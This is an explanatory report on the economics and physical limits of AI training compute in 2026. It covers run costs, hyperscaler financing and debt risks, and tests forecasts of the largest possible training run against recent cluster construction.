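In early 2026, customers were willing to pay for more computing power than suppliers could provide, so money wasn't the tightest limit for everyone. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of the year, according to Epoch AI. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that in April, Anthropic's customers were running into usage limits and outages because the company didn't have enough capacity.

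For the largest buyers, physical supply was probably a tighter limit than money in 2026. It is less clear whether chips or power limited them more. The evidence that memory and wafers held back chip supply comes largely from one firm, SemiAnalysis, though it follows the industry closely. A lab can also be waiting for chips at one site and for power at another.

### The cost of a training run

The cost of a training run usually means the hardware value it uses up plus electricity, though some estimates also include staff. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimates how much value the chips, servers and network lost during each run. By this method, GPT-4 cost about $40 million and Gemini Ultra about $30 million. Electricity was 2 to 6% of the cost of developing such models, while staff cost tens of millions of dollars, about as much as the chips.

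Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a run comparable to GPT-4's would have cost about $310 million by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is $490 million.

The same method works for a cluster of 100,000 GB200 GPUs, which draws about 170 megawatts. At $44 billion per gigawatt, the cluster costs $7.5 billion, including $5.1 billion for computing hardware. Suppose a lab uses the whole cluster for 95 days. Suppose also that the hardware lasts five years, the length of Anthropic's lease on its newest TPUs, and that the buildings and other equipment last 15. The lab pays $70 per megawatt-hour for electricity and 5.75% interest, the rate on most of the debt for those TPUs.

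| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | $5.1 billion × 95 days / 5 years | $265 million |
| Buildings and other equipment | $2.4 billion × 95 days / 15 years | $41 million |
| Electricity | 221 MW × 2,280 hours × $70 | $35 million |
| Interest | $7.5 billion × 5.75% × 95 days / 1 year | $112 million |
| Total | | $453 million |

At 40% MFU in BF16, this run would do about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 1.5 times the estimate for Grok 4. The cost depends on how long the hardware lasts, which Epoch AI notes is controversial. If the lab has to replace the hardware after three years, the run would cost $630 million.

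The lab needs $7.5 billion to do a run that costs $453 million, because it must have all the chips at once but uses up only a small part of their working lives. The gap was similar for GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues estimate that its hardware cost $800 million to buy, 20 times the cost of the run.

Renting doesn't fully solve this problem, because few cloud companies would buy 100,000 GPUs for a customer that wanted them for three months. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) says that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long contracts, so it has to keep paying for the chips long after any one training run ends.

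The final training run is also a small part of what a lab spends on research. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and other work, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's cloud computing bill rose from $6.8 billion that year to $16.3 billion in 2025, when roughly half of its computing power went to research and training. Half of the 2025 bill is about $8 billion, or 17 times the estimated cost of training Grok 4. A company that could pay for a run like Grok 4's but not for the earlier experiments would have trouble deciding what to train.

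These budgets are still growing quickly. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

### How many companies can afford a frontier site

The New Carlisle site has cost about $35 billion and has 1.1 gigawatts of total power, according to Epoch AI figures reported by Tech Jack Solutions. In late November 2026, SpaceX, Oracle, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each owned one of the five largest sites, all of which had more than half of Colossus 2's computing capacity. The main labs using these sites were SpaceX's own lab, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

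Google is missing from this list only because it spreads its chips over more sites. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes a ranking that counts neighbouring campuses together. Google's groups of campuses around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio, rank first and second, although they also run ordinary cloud services. Including Google, about six companies own frontier-scale sites or groups of sites.

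Even these companies are running out of spare cash. According to Vanguard, investment by the large cloud companies rose from $241 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025, before the $777 billion in 2026. Epoch AI found that investment at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle was growing by 70% a year, while their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment, was growing by 23%. At those rates, investment would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

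The date varies a lot between companies. Oracle had already passed this point by June. On the same trends, Alphabet would reach it in early 2027, Meta later that year and Microsoft in 2028. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon was close and that its free cash flow, the cash left after investment, had fallen from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year.

A company that passes this point can still report a profit, because it pays for a data centre upfront but spreads the cost over many years in its accounts. To keep growing, though, it has to spend its savings, borrow or sell shares. The Decoder reports that Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon has sold bonds. According to FactSet (2026), the five companies are also turning to large leases.

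Analysts expect investment to level off after 2027. The forecasts in Vanguard's figures rise to about $1.1 trillion that year and then stay between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Recent forecasts have been too low, though. The average forecast for 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. If spending did level off, the stock of chips would keep growing, but much more slowly than it has since 2022.

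### How Anthropic borrowed $50 billion

Anthropic's annualised revenue was below $9 billion when it announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found that nearly $50 billion of debt was funding the programme, and argued that financing is therefore unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier labs.

Anthropic didn't borrow most of this money itself. Investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the TPUs, and it then covers much of what is still owed to the lenders it has agreed to protect.

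| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

The B lenders are also repaid last, so the extra 2.75 points they receive over A2 overstate the value of Broadcom's promise. Broadcom has a reason to help because it supplies the TPUs.

The buildings have similar financing. Project companies at five sites borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. They lease it to the cloud company Fluidstack, which leases it to Anthropic. Google, which also benefits when Anthropic uses more TPUs, has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

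Per gigawatt, the debt comes to at most $34.5 billion for chips and about $10.6 billion for buildings. The total is close to the $44 billion that Epoch AI gives as a typical cost, so lenders seem to be financing nearly the whole project.

This is good evidence that a lab can get tens of billions of dollars of equipment before it has the revenue to buy it. Much of the money was arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped to $47 billion a year by May 2026, so lenders weren't simply reacting to that growth. But only 13% of the chip debt lacked Broadcom's support. The case shows that investors will lend to a lab when a much richer company shares the risk, but a lab without such a partner couldn't count on getting similar loans.

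The arrangement also has to grow, because Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts for frontier labs by 2028. At $44 billion per gigawatt, that would cost about $880 billion, nearly 18 times the debt for Anthropic's programme. Google's investment is on course to exceed its operating cash flow in early 2027, so Google may become more careful about backing other companies' rent.

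### Warnings about the debt

Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* compares the spending to a leveraged buyout, in which investors borrow to buy a company and rely on its future earnings to repay the loan. The bet fails if earnings are too low or too late, or if interest rates rise. Dubach also asks what would happen if the cost of running AI models fell 100-fold before the data centres had paid for themselves. Jefferies warned of overinvestment in May 2026, and expected the cloud companies to spend 92% of their operating cash flow on AI infrastructure that year, up from 41% in 2023.

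Chips are risky collateral for loans because they lose value as better ones appear. Performance per dollar has been improving by 30 to 37% a year. At that rate, a new chip in five years would do about four to five times as much for the same price, so an old one would be worth a quarter of its original price or less. If a lab stopped paying because demand for AI had collapsed, many other chips would probably be for sale too, and the lenders would get even less. Broadcom and Google would also be losing business just when they had to cover the losses.

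So far, demand has grown fast enough to avoid this. Rental prices rose in 2026, which makes existing chips worth more, and Anthropic's revenue grew about fivefold in the first five months of the year. This supports Epoch AI's argument about the near term, but Dubach's concern remains because most of the loans have years to run and the market hasn't been through a fall in demand.

The size of the economy also limits how much more can be spent. Total spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world economic output. Epoch AI calculates that once the top labs can no longer grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips, spending would have to more than double each year for their computing power to quadruple. It thinks that would be possible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

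### What smaller labs can afford

An H100 on a one-year contract cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Customers were still renewing contracts at those rates in 2026, so the price is probably between $2 and $3. The table assumes $2.50 an hour and, where the GPU-hours aren't known, estimates them using an MFU of 40% in BF16.

| Run | GPU-hours | Cost in 2026 |
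|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.22 million | $0.5 million |
| DeepSeek-V3, including post-training | 2.8 million | $7 million |
| GPT-4, reported total | 15 million | $38 million |
| Llama 3 405B | 27 million | $67 million |
| Grok 4, estimated | 246 million | $615 million |

A start-up or a well-funded university could now pay to repeat GPT-3's training run, which only OpenAI and a few others could have afforded in 2020. Most of them still could not afford to repeat GPT-4's. Renting H100s for it would cost about as much as Cottier and colleagues' estimate for the original run, because a cloud company's price also has to cover idle time, interest and profit.

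At 30 to 37% a year, hardware improvements alone would take seven to nine years to cut these costs tenfold, so a run like Grok 4's would still cost about $60 million in the mid-2030s. Better methods have cut costs much faster. Repeating the training of DeepSeek-V3, which roughly matched GPT-4o, would cost less than a fifth as much as repeating GPT-4's. A smaller lab that wants the abilities of an older frontier model should therefore use newer methods rather than repeat the original run.

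Universities mostly work with chips at least one generation behind the frontier, judging by Air Street Press's counts of how often research papers mention each type. It projects 15,327 mentions of the A100 for 2026, compared with 9,823 for the H100 and H200 and 902 for Blackwell GPUs. Papers appear months after the work behind them, and the largest labs publish little, so the counts reflect open research better than the whole industry.

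Public supercomputers give researchers access to larger clusters. Germany's JUPITER has 23,536 Nvidia GPUs from the H100's generation. If it did nothing else and ran at 40% MFU, it could match GPT-4's reported training compute in 27 days, but it would need 20 months to match the estimate for Grok 4. The French start-up Mistral has a cluster of 13,800 GB300s, which could match GPT-4 in 18 days and Grok 4 in 14 months.

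Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing power, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* puts the United States at 77.6% and China at 10.8% of the capacity in a database that runs to 2025 but misses many clusters.

Some smaller countries also plan to buy large numbers of chips. HUMAIN, a Saudi company, has announced plans for up to 600,000 GB300s, which would slightly exceed the present capacity of Colossus 2, and South Korea has a national programme for 260,000 Blackwell GPUs. But a large site may not give a country's own researchers much to train on. The largest site planned in the United Arab Emirates, with 2 million H100-equivalents due in 2028, is for OpenAI.

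## Forecasts of the largest possible training run, tested against 2026

A data centre with 2 million H100-equivalents would be larger than any that exists today, but by 2028 it may be too small for the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of fourfold to sixfold. Several forecasts extend trends like this to 2030 or calculate where they must stop. The oldest one discussed here dates from August 2024, so it can now be checked against more than two years of construction.

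### Faster chips, more chips and longer runs

Epoch AI measured three of the factors behind the growth in training computation, for models that were among the ten largest of their time, starting in 2018:

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of the total growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53 times | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41 times | 27% |

The factors multiply, so their shares come from logarithms. For the number of chips:

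log 1.69 / (log 1.69 + log 1.53 + log 1.41) ≈ 0.4

Multiplying the three rates gives growth of 3.6 times a year, compared with 4.2 times when Epoch AI measured the total directly. The figures differ because data on many models are incomplete. MFU also seems to have risen by about 10% a year, but Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models.

Faster chips therefore explain about a quarter of the growth. The rest came from labs using more chips and running them for longer.

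Runs may soon stop getting longer. If a run has to finish by a certain date, it can be longer only if it starts earlier, with older chips and older methods. Epoch AI estimates that better methods make training three times as efficient each year and that better hardware gives 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. Together, these make a lab's money go about 4.05 times as far after a year's wait. For a run of T years, the useful computation is then proportional to

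T / 4.05^T

This is largest when T = 1 / ln 4.05 ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Run length has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and on that trend would reach the limit around May 2027, though Epoch AI gives a range of August 2025 to September 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, the fivefold yearly growth in training compute would fall to 5 / 1.4 ≈ 3.6-fold unless labs added chips faster. Labs might also add new chips to a run already under way.

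Clusters have grown more slowly than training runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the 16-bit speed of the leading clusters grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025, as the number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year. Training compute grew faster because runs got longer and labs moved to faster number formats. Companies also had spare capacity, since their largest clusters had about ten times the speed that the largest training runs needed.

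### How fast do chips improve?

The main studies disagree. Epoch AI looked at 47 accelerators in 2023, while Del Sozzo and colleagues looked at 102 Nvidia datacenter GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. They also analysed the fastest GPU of each year separately. The table gives the time each quantity took to double, in years:

| | Epoch AI | Del Sozzo and colleagues, all GPUs | Del Sozzo and colleagues, fastest each year |
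|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit speed | 2.3 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| 16-bit speed | no trend given | 1.43 | 1.32 |
| Memory size | 4 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.1 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Price | no trend given | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Power | no trend given | 15 | 8.5 |

Much of the disagreement about speed comes from tensor cores. Epoch AI left them out of its main trend and separately counted a roughly tenfold gain from switching from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues used the fastest unit on each chip, because tensor cores and ordinary cores compete for the same space. The H100's 32-bit speed is therefore about 66 TFLOP/s in Epoch AI's trend and about 495 TFLOP/s in Del Sozzo and colleagues' trend, although the tensor-core format used for the higher figure has only 19 bits.

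The forecasts also depend on which chips are included. Epoch AI's list covers accelerators from several companies and gives a rarely used chip the same weight as a popular one, while Del Sozzo and colleagues used only the product line that most labs buy.

The 16-bit trend describes what labs gained well, but it includes changes that Nvidia can't repeat. Nvidia's GPUs had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the trend uses 32-bit speeds for the older chips. At 62% a year, speed rose about 6,100-fold in 18 years. If a one-time gain from tensor cores and 16-bit arithmetic accounts for a factor of ten, the remaining 610-fold rise is a doubling every 1.9 years, which is a more cautious rate for a forecast.

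Recent chips have done somewhat better than that. From the A100 in 2020 to Rubin in 2026, peak BF16 throughput rose from 312 to 4,000 TFLOP/s, doubling every 1.6 years. Comparing BF16 on the A100 with FP8 on Rubin gives a doubling time of one year.

Gains from smaller formats will run out, though. Under "Huang's law", Nvidia's chips improved a thousandfold, from 19 TFLOP/s on the P100 in 2016 to 20,000 on the B200 in 2024. A factor of four comes from going from 16 bits to four, and a factor of two from counting sparse matrices. The remaining factor of 132 comes from faster dense 16-bit arithmetic. A two-bit format would have only four possible values, and a single bit can store little more than a sign. Even if training worked with one bit, only two halvings would be left, and Del Sozzo and colleagues consider further shrinking implausible.

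Nvidia can also devote more of the chip to low-precision arithmetic, as it did when it cut the B300's 64-bit hardware, but the amount of other hardware it can remove is limited.

Higher prices offset some of the gains in speed. Across all the GPUs, 16-bit speed rose 62% a year, while 16-bit speed per dollar rose 41%.

### Why more chips leave less work for each one

Even a lab with unlimited chips couldn't make a training run as large as it liked. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how large a run can be if it has to finish in three months. Within that time, a run with ten times the computation needs ten times as many chips at the same MFU, which is possible only if the work can be divided among them.

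They assume that a lab trains on 20 tokens per parameter, which DeepMind researchers found in 2022 to be about the best use of a fixed amount of computation. For a dense model, the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × 20 × parameters = 120 × parameters²

A run 100 times as large therefore has ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens.

The lab can't simply put the extra tokens into bigger batches. A batch gives an estimate of which way to change the weights, and a bigger batch makes the estimate more precise. Once it is precise enough, more tokens add little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use this formula:

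progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

At the critical batch size, a training step makes half the maximum possible progress, and doubling the batch raises this only to two-thirds. Beyond the critical batch size, a lab is better off using extra tokens for more steps. Steps run one after another, so each must be faster to fit more of them in the same time.

To make each step faster, the lab has to cut the matrix multiplications into smaller pieces. We can picture a multiplication as a box whose sides are the two dimensions of the weight matrix and the number of tokens. The arithmetic is proportional to the box's volume, and the data moved is proportional to its surface area. With eight times as many chips, each gets a box with sides half as long. It does an eighth of the arithmetic but moves a quarter of the data, so it moves twice as much data per FLOP.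 As the lab adds more chips, they eventually spend more time waiting for data than calculating.

### From an H100 server to 10^28 FLOP

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find the smallest piece of work that keeps an eight-GPU H100 server busy. If the server has to exchange results with others over the InfiniBand network after each multiplication, its piece of the weight matrix must measure at least about 26,400 × 26,400. The server must also process at least about 590 tokens at a time, because it reads and updates its running total of the gradients for each small group of tokens, and memory bandwidth limits how fast it can do this.

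They assume a batch of 4 million tokens and a model with 100 layers, each on its own pipeline stage. The largest number of servers that can work efficiently is then:

servers = batch size × parameters / (4 × layers × 26,400² × 590)

The 4 is there because each layer has two matrices and each pipeline stage needs at least two microbatches to avoid idle time.

A larger model allows more servers, but the servers it needs grow with the square of its parameters. The two numbers are equal at about 12.5 trillion parameters. Such a model would train on 250 trillion tokens, using 2.4 million H100s at their full BF16 speed:

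120 × (12.5 × 10^12)² ≈ 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP

The cluster would have to finish each training step in an eighth of a second, whereas training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s took about six seconds per step.

A more detailed simulation by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph gives almost the same answer. They define the limit as the point where utilisation falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. On H100s, the limit is 2 × 10^28 FLOP for dense models and 7 × 10^28 for mixture-of-experts models. The A100's limit for dense models is slightly higher, at 3 × 10^28, because arithmetic speed increased more from the A100 to the H100 than network and memory bandwidth did.

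A lab can go past this point if it accepts lower efficiency. Once bandwidth is the bottleneck, using ten times as many GPUs would roughly halve utilisation, so the cluster would still be about five times as fast.

### The latency limit

At around 10^31 FLOP, adding chips stops helping at all. Even a tiny matrix multiplication took about 4.5 microseconds on an A100 when Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured it, and sending the result to other GPUs takes a similar time. They therefore allow 9 microseconds for each multiplication. A layer has two multiplications in the forward pass and two that must follow one another in the backward pass, so a step through 100 layers takes at least:

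4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

Three months has room for about 2.2 billion such steps. With 4 million tokens in each, the model could train on 8.6 quadrillion tokens, enough for 430 trillion parameters:

120 × (4.3 × 10^14)² ≈ 2 × 10^31 FLOP

This limit is far away. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that even a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 H100 rental prices.

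### What would raise the limits

Both limits depend heavily on the batch size and the number of layers. If the batch could be ten times as large for a model with the same number of layers, the limits would be 100 times as high. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect batch size and the number of layers to grow at similar rates as models get larger, so the effects would roughly cancel.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute. They reason that a better model makes smaller errors, which take more examples to detect. DeepSeek's researchers had reported much faster growth, close to the cube root. At that rate, the largest efficient training run on H100s would be 3 × 10^33 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^28. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic, because many of DeepSeek's models trained on more than 20 tokens per parameter.

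The assumed batch size of 4 million tokens already looks low. Meta used batches of 16 million tokens for Llama 3 405B, which has 126 layers. Starting from those numbers raises the formula's limit tenfold, to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, if batch size and depth grow together from there.

Better hardware would also help. The simulation gave these limits for H100s with imaginary improvements:

| Hardware | Dense models (FLOP) | Mixture of experts (FLOP) |
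|---|---|---|
| Eight-GPU servers joined by InfiniBand | 2 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^28 |
| The same, with a tenth of the latency | 1 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^28 |
| NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^29 |
| NVLink speed and a tenth of the latency | 5 × 10^31 | 1 × 10^32 |

A Blackwell rack is a step towards NVLink speed between all GPUs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat each server as one large chip, and we can do the same with a rack. If network and memory bandwidth are the only bottlenecks, their formulas make the limit proportional to:

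(GPUs per scale-up domain)² × (network bandwidth per GPU)⁴ × (memory bandwidth per GPU)² / (speed per GPU)⁴

Blackwell is 2.5 times as fast as the H100 and has 2.4 times the memory bandwidth, but its InfiniBand connection is no faster. In eight-GPU servers, it would lower the limit to about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. With 72 GPUs in the domain, the limit rises 81-fold, to about 2 × 10^29. These figures are very rough because they depend on fourth powers, but they suggest that the faster chip would have made the limit much lower without the larger domain.

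Google's TPU 8t pod of 9,600 chips is closer still to the imaginary case, although its torus network adds delays.

In these formulas, the limit also grows with the square of the time allowed, so a nine-month run could be nine times as large as a three-month one.

Other assumptions make the limits too high. The simulation assumes that hardware never fails, although real clusters of this size stop at least once an hour, and that routers always give every expert the same amount of work.

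### A run on 100,000 Blackwell GPUs

OpenAI hasn't published how much computation it used to train GPT-6 Astra. As an illustration, 100,000 Blackwell GPUs running for 90 days at 40% MFU in BF16 would perform about 8 × 10^26 FLOP.

At 40% of the FP8 peak, the total would be twice as large, about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. But researchers have measured gains of around 30% from FP8, so the total would probably be closer to 1 × 10^27 FLOP.

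All of these are well below 10^28. OpenAI's next cluster could come closer. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online. In 90 days, that many Blackwells could do 3 × 10^27 FLOP in BF16 or at most 6 × 10^27 in FP8. A 90-day BF16 run of 10^28 FLOP would take about 1.3 million Blackwells, more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2.

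In November 2024, Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* said that training might reach the limit of 2 × 10^28 FLOP in about three years, or late 2027. If the largest runs in late 2026 typically use 8 × 10^26 FLOP, fivefold annual growth would reach the limit around late 2028, a year later than the paper suggested. By then labs will be using Blackwell and Rubin racks, so the H100's limit will no longer be relevant. No lab has come close enough to the limit to test the calculation.

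### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. That would exceed GPT-4 by about as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. The forecast is about what is technically feasible and doesn't predict that a lab will pay for it. It gives a range for each possible obstacle, assuming runs of two to nine months:

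| Obstacle | Expected by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 1 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several regions | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips available for training | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | no change in technology | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

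Epoch AI expected power to become the tightest limit, followed by chips. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is about 5,000 times as large as Llama 3 405B's, for which the cluster needed 27 megawatts. Epoch AI assumed that chips would become four times as efficient, that FP8 would double this again, and that runs would last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

27 MW × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 6 GW

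Training compute has so far grown roughly as the forecast requires. To go from Llama 3's 4 × 10^25 FLOP in mid-2024 to 2 × 10^29 in 2030, it must grow about 4.1 times a year. At that rate, the largest run in late 2026 would use 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, which is between the BF16 and FP8 totals for the 100,000-GPU example. A lab starting from 8 × 10^26 FLOP would need fourfold growth every year to reach the target by the end of 2030, or more than sixfold to reach it a year earlier.

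The known runs are smaller. The largest with a public estimate is still Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Training compute grew about 3.9-fold a year from GPT-4's reported total to Grok 4, which was released in mid-2025. Evidence for the pace since then depends on a guess about Astra.

Power has grown faster than Epoch AI expected. Colossus 2 has already passed the lower end of the range for a single campus, more than a year before any company plans to reach 2 gigawatts. Epoch AI's central estimate had AI data centres in the United States growing from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 30 in 2030, or 47% a year, which implies 6.5 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The 16 million H100-equivalents probably running worldwide by then would have drawn 14 to 21 gigawatts at the efficiency of recent sites. If three-quarters were in the United States, the share Pilz and colleagues found earlier that year,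 those in the country would have drawn 10 to 16 gigawatts.

Chip supply is harder to judge. Epoch AI assumed that one company could use 10 to 40% of it for a single run, but according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI had only about 10 to 15% at the end of 2025 for all its work, including serving customers. But the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If the world's stock of 20 million H100-equivalents grew at the same rate, it would reach nearly 800 million by the end of 2029. A company with an eighth of that would have 100 million, Epoch AI's central estimate.

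The run itself would need far fewer. At 40% of the FP8 peak for nine months:

2 × 10^29 / (1,979 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 270 × 86,400) ≈ 11 million H100-equivalents

Eleven million is seven and a half times Colossus 2's total. If the site record kept doubling every seven months, one campus could reach that number in the summer of 2028. Companies plan slower growth. Meta expects 3.7 million in January 2028, which implies a doubling every ten or eleven months. At that rate, a site would reach 11 million in mid-2029. Its computing hardware would draw about 9 gigawatts at Colossus 2's efficiency, or about 4 gigawatts if efficiency improved 40% a year. The lower figure is within Epoch AI's range.

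The data limit hasn't been tested. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super used 25 trillion tokens, while a dense model trained with 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 820 trillion at 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web had about 500 trillion words of unique text, and thought that images, video and audio might triple the available data.

The forecast still looks feasible in late 2026. Power and chips are on course, but reaching the target needs three or four more years of growth, and the largest companies are running short of spare cash.

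### Forecasts of cluster size

Pilz and colleagues made a more specific forecast in April 2025. If trends continued, the leading cluster in June 2030 would have 2 million chips and a 16-bit speed of 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. It would cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. Their starting point was Colossus 1 in March 2025, so we can work out where the same trends should have been by November 2026:

| | Colossus 1, March 2025 | Trend for November 2026 | Colossus 2, November 2026 |
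|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (FLOP/s) | 2.0 × 10^20 | 9 × 10^20 | 1.5 × 10^21 |
| Power for the whole site | 300 MW | 950 MW | 1,500–1,900 MW |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | $20 billion | about $37 billion |

The cost of Colossus 2 is an estimate that assumes $30 billion per gigawatt of IT power. The largest cluster has grown faster than the trend on all three measures. One reason is that Pilz and colleagues included government and university clusters, which grew only 1.9-fold a year, while company-owned ones grew 2.7-fold. The forecast for 2030 could still be about right. If the largest cluster's performance doubles only every ten or eleven months from now on, as the plans for early 2028 imply, it will reach 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s in spring 2030.

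Lee made two shorter-term forecasts in December 2025, when the largest data centre could do just over 20 GPT-4-scale runs a month. Lee expected Colossus 2 to more than double this by the end of 2026. It had done so by November, when it had about three times the capacity of the previous December's largest site, enough for roughly 60 runs a month. Lee also expected Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin to manage more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. By the same method, that would take more than 5 million H100-equivalents. The largest capacity now planned for January 2028 is 3.7 million, so this forecast is probably too high.

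Training computation could fall below both trends and plans if money runs short. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that it will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that progress which took six years would take 20 to 25. Growth would slow by about that much if labs stopped adding chips and lengthening runs. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for 27% of past growth, so growth from them alone would be 3.7 times slower, or about 1.4-fold a year. Analysts also expect investment to level off after 2027, although their forecasts for 2026 were much too low.

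### When the final run is only part of the work

GPT-5 is a good reason to doubt the assumption behind all these forecasts, that the size of the largest run is what matters. Each earlier GPT model used roughly 100 times as much computation as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. Instead, OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, its large and disappointing predecessor from early 2025.

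OpenAI got more out of post-training, including reinforcement learning, and spent more on experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, GPT-5 probably took more total computation than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A forecast of the largest single run could therefore miss much of what makes models better.

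Epoch AI also predicted that OpenAI would return to larger runs with GPT-6, once it worked out how to use more computation in post-training. Astra seems to fit that prediction, although we can't be certain that it used more computation than GPT-4.5 without a published total. GPT-5 may have been only a pause in the growth of training runs.

Experiments and reinforcement learning also need chips, so the forecasts of power and chip supply apply to them too. Epoch AI finds that spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Hardware provides about 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year, so their total computation would be growing about 5.4-fold and fourfold a year, respectively, which is close to the growth in training runs.

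This objection most weakens the forecast based on the data-movement limit. That limit applies only to chips that have to finish every training step together, and much of the work in reinforcement learning doesn't require that. A lab that relied mostly on reinforcement learning could put more than 10^28 FLOP into a model without any single synchronised job reaching the limit.
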